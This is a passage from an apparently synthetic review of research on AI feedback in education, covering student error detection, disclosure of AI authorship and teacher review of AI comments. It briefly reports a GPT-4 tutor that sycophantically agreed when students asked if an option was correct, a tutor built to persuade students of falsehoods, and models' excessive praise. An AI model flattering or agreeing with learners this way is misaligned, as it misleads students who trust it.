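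An ordinary tutor doesn't try to persuade students of falsehoods, as this model did, so the percentages would be different in a classroom. Learning from experience is at least as hard there, because a comment on a draft has no answer key, and a student who follows bad advice may get a disappointing grade weeks later without knowing which comment to blame. Distrust doesn't necessarily reduce use. In the small interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students said they trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, mainly because it was always available and they could ask it questions anonymously.

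### Telling students that the tool makes mistakes

The easiest remedy is a warning. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested one in spring 2024 with 199 students on an advanced database course at a Canadian university. The students answered a hard multiple-choice question alone, then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its accuracy.

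The tutor answered this question badly, which the researchers had not intended. Students often asked it whether a particular option was correct, and it tended to agree, which made its answers misleading. After students used the tutor, the class's average score fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

After students consulted the tutor, scores fell by 0.05 among those who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among those who did not. If reminders made no difference, a result like this would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but just short of the usual standard. Students with reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average, versus 22), perhaps because they were questioning it more. The study did not count how many errors students noticed or test what they remembered later. The researchers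 recommend reminders as an easy precaution, which is reasonable, though scores still fell slightly among students who saw them.

These students had also worked out their own answer beforehand and started with little trust in chatbots (3.15 out of 7), but neither was enough to protect them. Some wrote that they would trust the tutor because their instructor had approved it, so a school that provides an official tool may unintentionally discourage students from checking its feedback.

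A warning can also change behaviour in a way that has little to do with catching errors. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were solving equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about the guidance, while the other read only that they should pay careful attention to the messages. Maddox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no errors.

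The warned students asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but made about as many mistakes and took about as long. The extra requests are weak evidence that students were checking the hints, because each new hint came from the same supposedly unreliable fox. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made students less sure of themselves, or more reflective about the guidance. There were no errors to find, so the experiment couldn't measure whether students would notice them. Too many students missed the final test because of class cancellations for the researchers to report on learning.

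### Expressed uncertainty and shorter answers

A chatbot can also express doubt in its reply, or say less so that there is less to check. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried both with people learning science and technology subjects.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic, which makes sense because a gap between two steps is easier to see in a short reply. But learners did not consult other resources any more than before, and when the reasoning is sound, a beginner can usually catch a false fact only by looking it up.

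The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make its expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners working when they stop using the chatbot. A learner who rejects a wrong explanation still needs a correct one.

Constant doubt also gives no clue about which reply is wrong. Suppose 5% of a tool's comments are wrong. If it hedges on every comment, a hedged comment has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is what the student would have assumed anyway. If it hedges on 60% of its wrong comments and only 10% of its right ones, Bayes' rule gives

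P(wrong | hedged) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.24

A hedged comment now has a 24% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for one without a hedge. A student with ten minutes for checking would know to check the hedged comments first. During the pilot, a school can find out whether a tool hedges selectively by having the experts note which comments express doubt and compare these with the errors they found.

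### Lessons about errors, and learning the subject first

A longer lesson might achieve more than a one-line warning. *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, a study led by Grace Li at the University of Chicago, followed 19 high-school students through a two-and-a-half-hour lesson in June 2025 on why language models produce false information and how to check it. Before the lesson, all 19 agreed that these models can be inaccurate. But when answering questions about current events, 8 of them used a model's answers without checking. In a second task, students had to find ten sources for a debate, and 10 of them made sure all their links worked. Only 4 checked properly in both tasks.

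Before the lesson, only one student showed any understanding that a model's training data stops at a certain date. Afterwards, 16 did. Students' checking improved strongly in the current-events task but hardly changed in the search for sources. The study had no comparison group, and the students had chosen to attend an academic summer course. If the habit of checking didn't carry over from one task to another within a single lesson, a school can't count on it carrying over to comments on an essay, which students often can't check against a web page.

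In the Stevens article, Tiffany Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and introducing them later, for example when the class is revising for a test. None of these experiments directly compared early and later use, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Participants who knew little statistics lost the most when the chatbot made errors. In Steinbach and colleagues' study, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no detectable difference to how the feedback affected their learning. In the Illinois programming course, students with higher grades missed more of the wrong answers marked right.

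These findings may be compatible. Knowing a subject helps students judge comments on points they understand, but not on points they have misunderstood, and doing well in the subject overall can make them surer that they are right. A teacher who follows Li's advice could therefore check that the class understands the particular idea before turning the tool on, instead of going by students' grades or how far into the term it is.

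### Testing a class

A teacher can run a small version of these experiments on ungraded work. The teacher writes comments on a practice exercise, makes a few of them wrong, and asks students which they would follow and why. The errors should include both false praise and objections to correct work. Students will look much harder than usual if they know which exercise contains the errors, so it is better to tell them at the start of term that some exercise will include wrong comments. The teacher should give the correct answers in the same lesson. The Illinois researchers went back over the questions with students at the end of their sessions so that nobody left believing a false mark.

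If 30 students each receive feedback with two planted errors, the class has 60 chances to notice one. If they catch 9, the rate is 15%, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 26%. This estimate is precise enough to show that students can't be the only safeguard, but not to detect a modest improvement after a lesson on checking.

The teacher also needs to count how often students reject comments that are right. Suppose a class receives 400 comments over a term, of which 20 are wrong, and a stern warning halfway through would change its behaviour as follows:

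| | Wrong comments rejected (of 20) | Correct comments rejected (of 380) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 3 | 19 |
| With the warning | 6 | 76 |

The warning doubles the number of errors that students catch, but it also leads them to reject 57 pieces of good advice. Students become more suspicious of all feedback without getting better at telling correct feedback from incorrect. A follow-up question on the same idea, changed so that students cannot answer it from memory, would show whether the class learned more or less because of the warning.

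## Telling students where feedback comes from

Suppose a teacher has a language model draft comments on thirty student paragraphs about the Treaty of Versailles, then edits the comments and gives them to the students. One student gets the comment "Now show how anger about reparations turned into votes." The advice is sound whoever wrote it. If the teacher says that software drafted it, the student may take it less seriously and not revise the paragraph. If the teacher says nothing, the student will probably assume that the teacher wrote it, and may feel deceived on learning otherwise.

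Researchers have studied the first risk fairly often, though mostly by asking students for ratings. There is much less evidence on the second.

### Whether students can tell

Not telling students that feedback comes from AI only hides the source if they can't recognise it, and often they can't. In *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024), a study from EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, 457 students saw feedback from a person and from AI. Of these, 274 (60%) correctly said which was which, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised the AI more easily on coding projects than on short logical proofs. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students on a writing course correctly identified the source of every piece of feedback, but those on an operating systems course were right about the LLM's comments only 51% of the time.

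Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany one comment each, written by an expert, a fellow student or ChatGPT-4. Trainees who got ChatGPT's comments named the source correctly 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. They tended to attribute longer comments to experts.

Students still wonder where feedback comes from when no one tells them, though, and they can also mistake a person's writing for AI. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), the same person tutored 27 computing students by text chat in two sessions, presented as a human in one and as an AI in the other. Several students remarked that the "human" sounded like AI, and one called the tutor "scripted". So teachers who write every comment themselves may also have a reason to tell students so.

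### What a label does to ratings

The EPFL students saw no difference in quality or friendliness between AI and human feedback until the researchers revealed the source. They then marked the AI's feedback down or the human's up. *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) also reports that students who had guessed the source wrongly tended to rate the AI's feedback higher.

Two later papers from the same laboratory each report on 472 students. Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, found the same shift after disclosure across academic levels, genders and subjects. Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026), in *Can students judge like experts?*, used a rubric to compare 979 pieces of feedback and found that the AI feedback was about as good as the human feedback. Students' ratings depended largely on how credible they thought the provider was,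 and less on the quality of the feedback. The three papers probably share many of the same students, so they are closer to one large study than to three separate confirmations. But *GenAI or Teacher?* reports the same pattern among another 73 university students.

Asking people to rate the same comments again right after telling them that a machine wrote some of them can encourage them to change their ratings. A fairer test gives different people different labels from the start. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students read prepared messages that the researchers attributed to either educators or an LLM, and they judged the messages by their quality, not the label. However, Jacobsen and colleagues cite an experiment with randomly assigned labels in which teachers rated AI-written messages as less credible, useful and fair when the label said AI. Explaining to the teachers how a language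 model works did not change this. Vu and colleagues cite research in which people thought an AI source had more expertise than a human one. People often rate feedback lower when they are told it came from AI, but a school can't assume that its own students will.

Students are also right to discount some automated feedback. In an older study that Vu and colleagues describe, some students who believed that a computer had assessed their essays ignored its praise because they assumed it praised everyone. Language models tend to produce too much praise, so a student who ignores "You explain this clearly" may lose nothing. A student does lose something by ignoring sound advice, but a rating of the feedback can't show whether that happened.

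### What students do with the feedback

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, measured work instead of opinions. They recruited adults online for a four-part tutorial on making pictures with code, and analysed the results of 148. Claude Sonnet 4 commented on everyone's code after each part. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- 49 saw the comments after 5 seconds, labelled as AI.
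- 49 saw them after 60 seconds, labelled as AI.
- 50 saw them after 60 seconds, labelled as the work of a human teaching assistant.

People normally answer more slowly than software, so the middle group was needed to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the wait. People who waited 60 seconds for AI comments wrote longer and more complex programs than those who waited 5 seconds, perhaps because the pause gave them time to think.

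At the end, 23 of the 50 people whose comments were labelled as human said they did not believe the label. The other 27 believed it or were unsure. The table compares each group with the people who waited just as long for comments labelled as AI. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.5 is medium-sized.

| Outcome | Believed the human label or unsure (27) | Did not believe it (23) |
|---|---|---|
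| Time on task | +0.61 | −0.70 |
| Time with the tutorial window active | +0.56 | −0.68 |
| Length of code | +0.33 | −0.82 |
| Complexity of code | +0.22 | −0.77 |

Believers spent about 16 minutes on each part, compared with 12 for the AI-labelled group. That difference was statistically significant by the usual standard but not by the stricter one the researchers had set in advance, and the differences in believers' code could easily be due to chance. Among disbelievers, 26% said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

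Morris and Maes suggest that a believable human presence motivates people and that an unbelievable one is worse than an honest AI label. However, they randomised the label, not whether people believed it. They asked about belief only at the end, when people who had lost interest might have been readier to conclude that no human was there. Those who believed the label and those who didn't had been alike beforehand in age, coding experience and attitudes to AI, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is safer to keep all 50 people together. Averaging the two columns by group size gives roughly no difference in time on task and slightly shorter, simpler code, so falsely naming a human had no benefit on average.

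Strangers in an online study have little reason to believe that an assistant they can't see is real. Students who know their teacher would presumably believe the label more often, and the teacher would have more to lose if they stopped believing it.

Jacobsen and colleagues also measured whether trainees acted on the feedback. The trainees read a learning goal for a mathematics lesson that had three faults, then rewrote it using the comment they had received. Among the 85 who got ChatGPT's comments, those who thought a fellow student had written them rated them 1.2 points more useful, on a scale of 1 to 10, than those who correctly named the LLM. But neither the trainees' beliefs about the source nor their ratings made a detectable difference to how many suggestions they carried out; only the quality of the comment did. They carried out 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and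 42% of the students'.

The instructions weaken this evidence that bias against AI is harmless in practice. The researchers told the trainees to carry out the comment's suggestions and not to use their own ideas, whereas a student at home with a draft can ignore a comment altogether. The trainees also hadn't written the learning goal themselves, so they had no pride in it to defend.

In the coding study, the label had no significant effect on how helpful people found the comments, though those who believed the label behaved very differently from those who didn't. In the German study, ratings varied with the supposed source but behaviour didn't. A school that wants to know whether disclosure makes students ignore feedback should look at their revisions, because a satisfaction survey could miss a change in behaviour or suggest one that didn't happen.

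### Low trust and frequent use

In the largest survey on trust, Henderson and colleagues questioned 6,960 students at four Australian universities between August and October 2024 (Open Forum, *How students use*). Half had asked AI for feedback. In *How and why do students use GenAI feedback?*, Glessmer (2025) reports that over four-fifths of these students found both AI and teacher feedback helpful, but nine in ten trusted their teachers' feedback and only six in ten trusted the AI's. The true gap in trust is probably wider, because students who had never asked AI for feedback did not answer the comparison, and doubts about its quality and trustworthiness were among their main reasons for not using it.

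*SlideItRight* (2025) found a similar split on a smaller scale. Of the students who received AI comments, 88% said they could act on them but only 50% considered them reliable. For human comments the figures were 68% and 82%.

It can be perfectly sensible to follow advice from a source one doesn't much trust. Suppose a comment has a probability *p* of being right. Following it gains *g* marks if it is right and loses *l* marks if it is wrong. On average, following it pays when

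*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or equivalently *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If a good revision would gain 3 marks and a bad one would lose 2, a student should follow feedback that is more than 40% likely to be right. A student who thinks the teacher is right 95% of the time and the chatbot 65% of the time should therefore follow both, despite trusting the teacher far more. The difference in trust affects the decision only when the two disagree, or when a wrong change would lose a lot of marks.

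Students often have no teacher's comments to compare with the AI's, and they rarely notice which of the AI's comments are wrong. Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2025), in *GenAI vs teachers who do students trust for feedback*, report that students valued AI because it was always available, gave as much feedback as they wanted and was less negative in tone. Asking it also felt less risky. Five of the 27 students in Vu's study felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor, and one said of the AI that "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge." The Australian survey dates from when few students had used a tool that knew their course materials, and Buckingham Shum and Girdler warn that such tools could change students' views considerably.

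This evidence doesn't show that distrust will make students learn less. Tanya Nazaretsky, who led the EPFL research, said that students who distrust AI feedback and pay less attention to it are less likely to improve. That is plausible, but her experiments recorded ratings, not learning. The University of Surrey's *AI could undermine meaningful learning unless feedback stays rooted in connection* reports that researchers argue students are more likely to act on human feedback because it reflects empathy and context. The trainees in Germany carried out more of ChatGPT's suggestions than the experts', but they didn't know which were which.

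### When an error or hidden AI comes to light

In Vu's study, the tutor sometimes made mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer. Students reported five mistakes when the tutor was labeled as AI and five when it was labeled as human. A mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. Their excuses differed more between the two labels than their reactions did. One student thought the AI "forgot" the correct answer because AI doesn't remember much, while another excused the "human" tutor by saying, "We humans make mistakes."

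This is direct evidence that one corrected error need not destroy trust, but the stakes were low. The sessions lasted about half an hour, no grade depended on them, and the students could not switch to another tutor, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped asking for help. The researchers also didn't check whether students believed the labels. Vu and colleagues cite older research in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it fail, and trusted it more once they knew why it made errors. A teacher who finds a wrong comment therefore has reason to tell the class what went wrong as well as correct it.

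If a teacher has concealed the software, the student believes the teacher wrote the comment and blames the teacher for both the error and the concealment. Evidence about what students do next is very limited. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. The student did not object to AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work and used the assessment criteria, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in without reading. Discovering undisclosed use would be a reason to go to someone else for help, though the student would still want to learn.

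On this account, hidden AI use leads students to stop asking the teacher questions, but not to give up on help altogether. This is one person's view, and no study here has revealed hidden AI use to a class and counted how many students kept coming back to the teacher. The closest behavioural evidence comes from the disbelievers in the coding tutorial who skimmed their feedback.

The teachers in Punjab predicted different reactions to their use of AI. One always told students about it because they recognised it anyway. Another expected students to dismiss feedback as unhelpful if they were told it came from AI, but was willing to disclose using AI to mark against a rubric, where the method is easy to explain. A third expected students to conclude that a teacher who used AI did not work hard. A teacher who also coordinated other teachers thought that parents who discovered AI-written messages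 would decide the school did not care about their child.

Students elsewhere, including some in the Cambridge focus groups, have raised similar concerns. Doyle (2025), in *They Want You To Read Their Work*, found that students largely shared teachers' worries about the effect on the teacher-student relationship. Students can react mildly when a person stays involved. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), university students generally could not tell which of their feedback AI had helped to write, and did not mention any loss of trust when interviewed. They still wanted a person involved, and were hesitant about feedback that came entirely from AI.

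### Three ways to word the note

A note that mentions only AI doesn't tell students whether the teacher read their work, which may be what they care about most. The three notes below could accompany the comments on the Versailles paragraph.

| Note | What the student can infer about the teacher |
|---|---|
| "This feedback was created with the help of AI." | Almost nothing. The teacher may have rewritten every comment or read none of them. |
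| "AI wrote these comments and I haven't read them. If one seems wrong, ask me on Thursday." | The teacher has not checked the comments but will answer questions about them. |
| "AI drafted these comments. I read your paragraph, checked them against the rubric and rewrote the second one." | The teacher has read the work, agrees with the comments and takes responsibility for them. |

The first note is honest but could be unfair to a careful teacher. A student who assumes the worst will think the teacher quickly copied and pasted feedback that actually took an hour to edit.

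Students learn from the second that any checking is up to them. They will miss most errors, so it suits practice exercises better than a draft of an important essay. The offer to answer questions matters because a student who doubts a comment can ask about it instead of just obeying or ignoring it.

The third note resembles one that Farooq and colleagues propose. In their design, the software records which comments the teacher changed and drafts a statement for the teacher to confirm. This would save time, but a teacher could confirm the statement without reading the student's work. The note would then be false, and a student who found out would have more reason to feel deceived than if there had been no note. Even a true note may encourage overtrust, since students in an earlier experiment said they would trust a tutor because their instructor had approved it. Naming the comment the teacher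 rewrote helps a little, because it reminds the student that the software got something wrong.

Farooq's team leaves it to future research to test whether notes about a teacher's review change how students respond, as do Morris and Maes. A department could run this test with comments that teachers have reviewed, since the first and third notes would both be true. It could give each student one of the two notes at random and count how many students make a particular suggested revision. If half of the students make the revision with the first note, the department would need about 170 students per note to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% with the third. One class is too small, but a large first-year course could run the test in a single assignment.

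## Having teachers review feedback before students see it

When teachers tell students they have checked the feedback, students have a reason to stop checking it themselves, so the teacher's check needs to be reliable. There is good reason to expect that it will be, because the teacher knows the subject, set the task and taught the lesson, whereas students miss most of the errors in feedback. A teacher can also spot comments that are true but useless, and can be held responsible for the feedback.

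In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou describes the standard reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". Schools began relying on this idea before anyone had tested it.

### What eighty minutes of checking achieves

Suppose a tool writes eight comments on each of thirty answers about the Treaty of Versailles, and 5% of the 240 comments (12) are wrong. If the teacher spends 20 seconds on each comment and catches half the errors, the review takes 80 minutes and six wrong comments still go to students.

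If the errors are scattered at random, the review lowers each student's chance of getting at least one wrong comment from 34% to 18%, so five or six students in the class are misled instead of ten. That is a real improvement, but it takes the teacher about 13 minutes per error caught. With a better tool that got only 1% of comments wrong, the teacher would catch about one error in the same 80 minutes, and a teacher who has just read a hundred good comments is probably less alert to the next bad one.

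Twenty seconds is long enough to read a comment and glance at the sentence it refers to. An expert in a pilot might spend three minutes on each comment, and at that rate the 240 comments would take 12 hours. The catch rate of one half is an assumption, but several experiments give some idea of whether it is realistic.

### How teachers respond to a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw an exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. A tool with central tendency bias makes both mistakes. The researchers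 chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI grader. They then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the mark the work deserved.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from fair mark, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for work worth 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
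| 5 for work worth 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the AI label left teachers 0.30 points further from the fair mark, an increase of 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, although the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When the researchers analysed both versions together, they found that the label had a larger effect for harsh marks.

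So automation bias was present, but it accounted for less than a third of a point out of ten. The suggested mark itself seems to have mattered more. Teachers could see that the suggested 5 was three points off by counting the correct answers, yet those who thought it came from a colleague still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark in one version and 1.93 in the other. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen.

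Every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show what marks they would have given without one. The technology site Silicon Canals points out that generous marking would bring teachers closer to the fair mark of 8 but take them further from the fair mark of 2. Generosity may therefore explain some of the 1.93, but it can't explain why teachers fell short of 8. A school should expect a reviewer to correct a wrong mark only part of the way, whether a person or software produced it.

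It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that severity made the AI look competent, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to teachers' ratings of the grader's ability. But teachers gave these ratings after marking, when those who had let a mark stand had a reason to think well of its source. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label raised ratings of ability.

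The teachers showed this bias even though they were generally sceptical about AI. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give schools no reason to assume that the teachers who are keenest to use AI will be the best at reviewing its feedback.

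This was one exercise in a short survey, with no real student's grade at stake. The researchers deliberately made the right mark easy to work out, whereas real scripts don't come with a list of correct answers. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity and tiredness could make teachers rely more on AI or judge more independently. They have registered a follow-up trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether explanations and information about the context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

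### Supervised tutoring in five schools

Google's LearnLM Team and the mathematics platform Eedi tested tutor review in live lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes their trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on the student's group. It randomly assigned each chat to one of 17 human tutors working alone or to LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model adapted for teaching. One of the same tutors supervised each LearnLM chat and had to approve, edit or replace every message before the student saw it.

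The tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. Of the 926 they edited, 44.3% needed a different pace, 33.6% needed clearer wording or context, and 19.5% needed a different tone. Changing the pace usually meant letting the student move on, because LearnLM kept asking students to explain answers they had already got right. One tutor described the typical reply as "No, I've got it." Most of the edits therefore dealt with problems that a check for factual errors would have missed.

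Students got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a supervised LearnLM chat, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no real difference. Students saw the same screen in both kinds of chat, so a label can't have influenced the result. On this evidence, supervised AI worked about as well as an experienced tutor and better than a hint.

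The trial can't show how much the supervision contributed, because no students used LearnLM without it. Students might have done just as well with the unedited drafts, or they might have lost patience and given up.

The error count may also be too low. The researchers report only five factual errors in all the drafts, the 0.14% rate that No More Marking relied on. In one of the five, LearnLM asked a student, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?", and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. All five were in drafts that tutors had edited. According to the description of the method, the researchers classified only edited drafts, so they would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved without editing.

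The errors that tutors missed reached students. If the 2,691 approved drafts contained errors at half the rate of the edited ones, there would be about seven more errors. Someone other than the tutors could have estimated the error rate by reading a random sample of approved drafts. Finding no errors in 299 of them would make a rate above 1% unlikely.

After the trial, the researchers estimated how much time supervision takes. Six tutors handled chats while six others played students. A supervised chat took longer (5.1 minutes, compared with 3.9), but a tutor could handle 3.5 at once instead of 2.3, so the hourly total rose 16%, from 35.4 chats to 41.2. However, a tutor who supervises more chats at once has less attention for each draft, and the researchers did not measure how many errors tutors missed at that speed.

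### Essay comments at Michigan

Written comments allow more time for checking than a live chat. In early 2025, researchers at the University of Michigan built a tool called FeedbackWriter and tested it in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each rubric criterion, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met it, and drafted a comment. The box for the final comment started empty, so students saw only what a teaching assistant put there. The teaching assistant could insert the draft, choose a comment instructors had used in earlier years, or write a new one.

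For the first assignment, some sections of the class got feedback that assistants had written with FeedbackWriter, and the rest got feedback they had written without AI. The groups swapped for the second assignment. According to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, the feedback written with AI raised the scores of revised essays by about 5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation, which is roughly equivalent to meeting two more of the rubric's criteria. Scores on a later test of the same economics did not differ significantly.

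The researchers used much the same GPT-4o procedure to score the essays as to draft the comments. If the model misapplied a criterion, a student who followed its advice could gain marks for meeting the wrong standard. The researchers argue that the comments gave hints rather than answers, and that the scores agreed reasonably well with an expert's. These are fair points, but having people mark the revised essays blind would have been a stronger test.

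The assistants took about as long with AI as without it, but they gave more feedback, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157. Their university's account, Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, says the team now hopes to free up time for office hours and individual help.

The assistants kept 88.7% of the model's judgments on the rubric and reversed 11.3%, but some of the judgments they kept may have been wrong. When an expert judged 60 essays separately, the model disagreed with the expert on 15.4% of criteria. If the model was wrong about equally often on the essays the assistants reviewed, they left at least a quarter of its mistakes in place, even assuming that all their changes were correct. This is a rough estimate, since it relies on one expert and experts disagree too. The expert made 2,100 judgments in just over 13 hours, or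 about 22 seconds each, which suggests that 20 seconds per comment is a realistic pace for a careful reader.

On first drafts, assistants reversed about 13% of judgments in the first assignment and 2% in the second. The researchers credit clearer rubrics. For example, they had replaced "Discuss policy choice sets for externalities as discussed in class" with an instruction to list at least two possible policies, such as taxes or tradable permits. The explanation is convincing, but different assistants used the tool for the second assignment, and some may have checked less closely.

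All the assistants interviewed said they made up their own minds before looking at the model's judgment. They also found its mistakes easier to correct when it was too strict. They could find the sentence the model had missed and reverse its judgment, but when it wrongly passed a criterion, one assistant admitted, "I might skip over something." In Greece, by contrast, teachers deferred more to the AI when it was harsh. Their task was different, though, because they could see which answers were wrong, whereas the assistants had to notice what an essay had left out. A reviewer of written comments should therefore check praise most carefully, since students are also least likely to check it.

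Besides correcting errors, the assistants made some comments more specific. One student wrote "substitutes" where the course required "substitutes in consumption". The model's general question might have left the student thinking the answer was complete, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several small comments with one about the concept. Their judgment may partly explain the better revisions, but again no group received the AI's comments unreviewed for comparison.

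### Telling teachers when to doubt the AI

If a tool flagged its doubtful judgments, teachers could focus on those. In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) tried this with 14 primary mathematics teachers in Singapore and a marking system that ran on OpenAI's o3 model. For each of 32 answers, teachers could mark alone or look at the AI's mark, which came with a high- or low-confidence tag and an explanation that either went through the marking step by step or summarised it. They could then accept or change the AI's mark.

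The first column of figures below covers all the answers, and the other two cover only answers where the teacher looked at the AI's mark.

| Explanation and tag | AI's mark accepted | Wrong AI marks changed | Correct AI marks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, high confidence | 84% | 57% | 5% |
| Step by step, low confidence | 48% | 62% | 14% |
| Summary, high confidence | 73% | 64% | 13% |
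| Summary, low confidence | 38% | 69% | 36% |

Low-confidence tags mainly made teachers less willing to leave the decision to the AI. Once teachers had looked at a wrong mark, a low-confidence tag made them only five percentage points more likely to change it, and it also led them to change more correct marks.

The detailed explanations made teachers less likely to change the AI's marks, whether those marks were right or wrong. One teacher thought the AI's mark was probably right because it was using the right rubric and guideline. Another pointed out that detailed reasons are still useful if a parent appeals, because they show where each mark came from. They are less useful for catching errors, since a model can cite the right rule and then misapply it.

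These catch rates of 57% to 69% suggest that assuming one half was only slightly pessimistic. If the teacher reviewed the 240 comments following the most trusting pattern in the table, they would catch about 7 of the 12 errors and change 11 of the 228 correct comments. Following the most suspicious pattern, they would catch about 8 errors but change 82 correct comments, which is 71 more unnecessary changes to catch one more error.

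The real rates could easily be lower. The researchers balanced the 32 answers between correct and incorrect AI marks, so errors were far more frequent than usual. In a larger test, the system was right on 98% of one-mark questions and 88% of longer ones, and teachers who rarely see mistakes have less reason to look for them. The 14 teachers worked for Geniebook, the company behind the system, as did two of the three authors.

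A school can measure what share of errors its teachers catch by planting known errors in the draft feedback, then removing any they miss before students see it. Uma and colleagues recommend similar exercises and compare them to pilots' training for autopilot failures.

Another method needs no planted errors. Two teachers review the same comments separately. If they find *a* and *b* errors, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

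*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

If two teachers each find six errors and three of those are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 3 = 12. Together they have found nine, so both have missed about three. The true number is probably higher, because the formula is accurate only if the two teachers' misses are unrelated, and both are likely to miss a plausible error.

### Judging first, sampling and targeting

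Because of anchoring, it may help if teachers judge a student's work before they see the AI's comments. For a Versailles paragraph, the teacher would read it and type a few words, such as "no link from anger to votes", before opening the comments. The teacher could then easily spot a comment that wrongly praises the explanation, or notice that the comments never mention the link. Uma and colleagues used this order in their practice round to reduce anchoring. At Michigan, the assistants chose it themselves, although the model's judgment was already on the screen. None of these studies compared this order with reading the AI's view first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

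It also takes longer, and a teacher short of time might check only some of the comments. The table compares four ways of reviewing the 240 comments. It assumes that reading an answer and noting its main problem takes two minutes and raises the share of errors caught from a half to three-quarters, and that a teacher who spends a full minute on one comment also catches three-quarters. Both three-quarters figures are invented.

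| Review design | Time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every comment for 20 seconds | 80 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| Judge each answer first, then read every comment | 140 minutes | 9 | 3 |
| Spend a minute on each of 60 random comments | 60 minutes | 2 | 10 |
| Spend a minute on each of the 48 most doubtful comments | 48 minutes | 5 | 7 |

Random checking catches few errors, but it is the only one of the less time-consuming designs that gives a fair estimate of the error rate. It can also lead to more corrections than the table suggests if the errors it finds have a common cause. For example, a teacher who finds two bad comments about reparations can correct the tool's instructions and have it rewrite every comment on that point.

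The figures for the most doubtful comments assume that they make up a fifth of the total and contain 59% of the errors. Yeadon and colleagues found that share of marking error in the fifth of structured physics answers on which several models disagreed most. For essays, where disagreement between models is a poor guide to error, they conclude that people should either mark the work in full or check the marks afterwards. For comments, a pilot may be a better guide to which ones need review. In AlGhamdi's exam, a teacher who reviewed only the comments on the drawing question would have read 5% of the total and seen 60% of the faulty ones.

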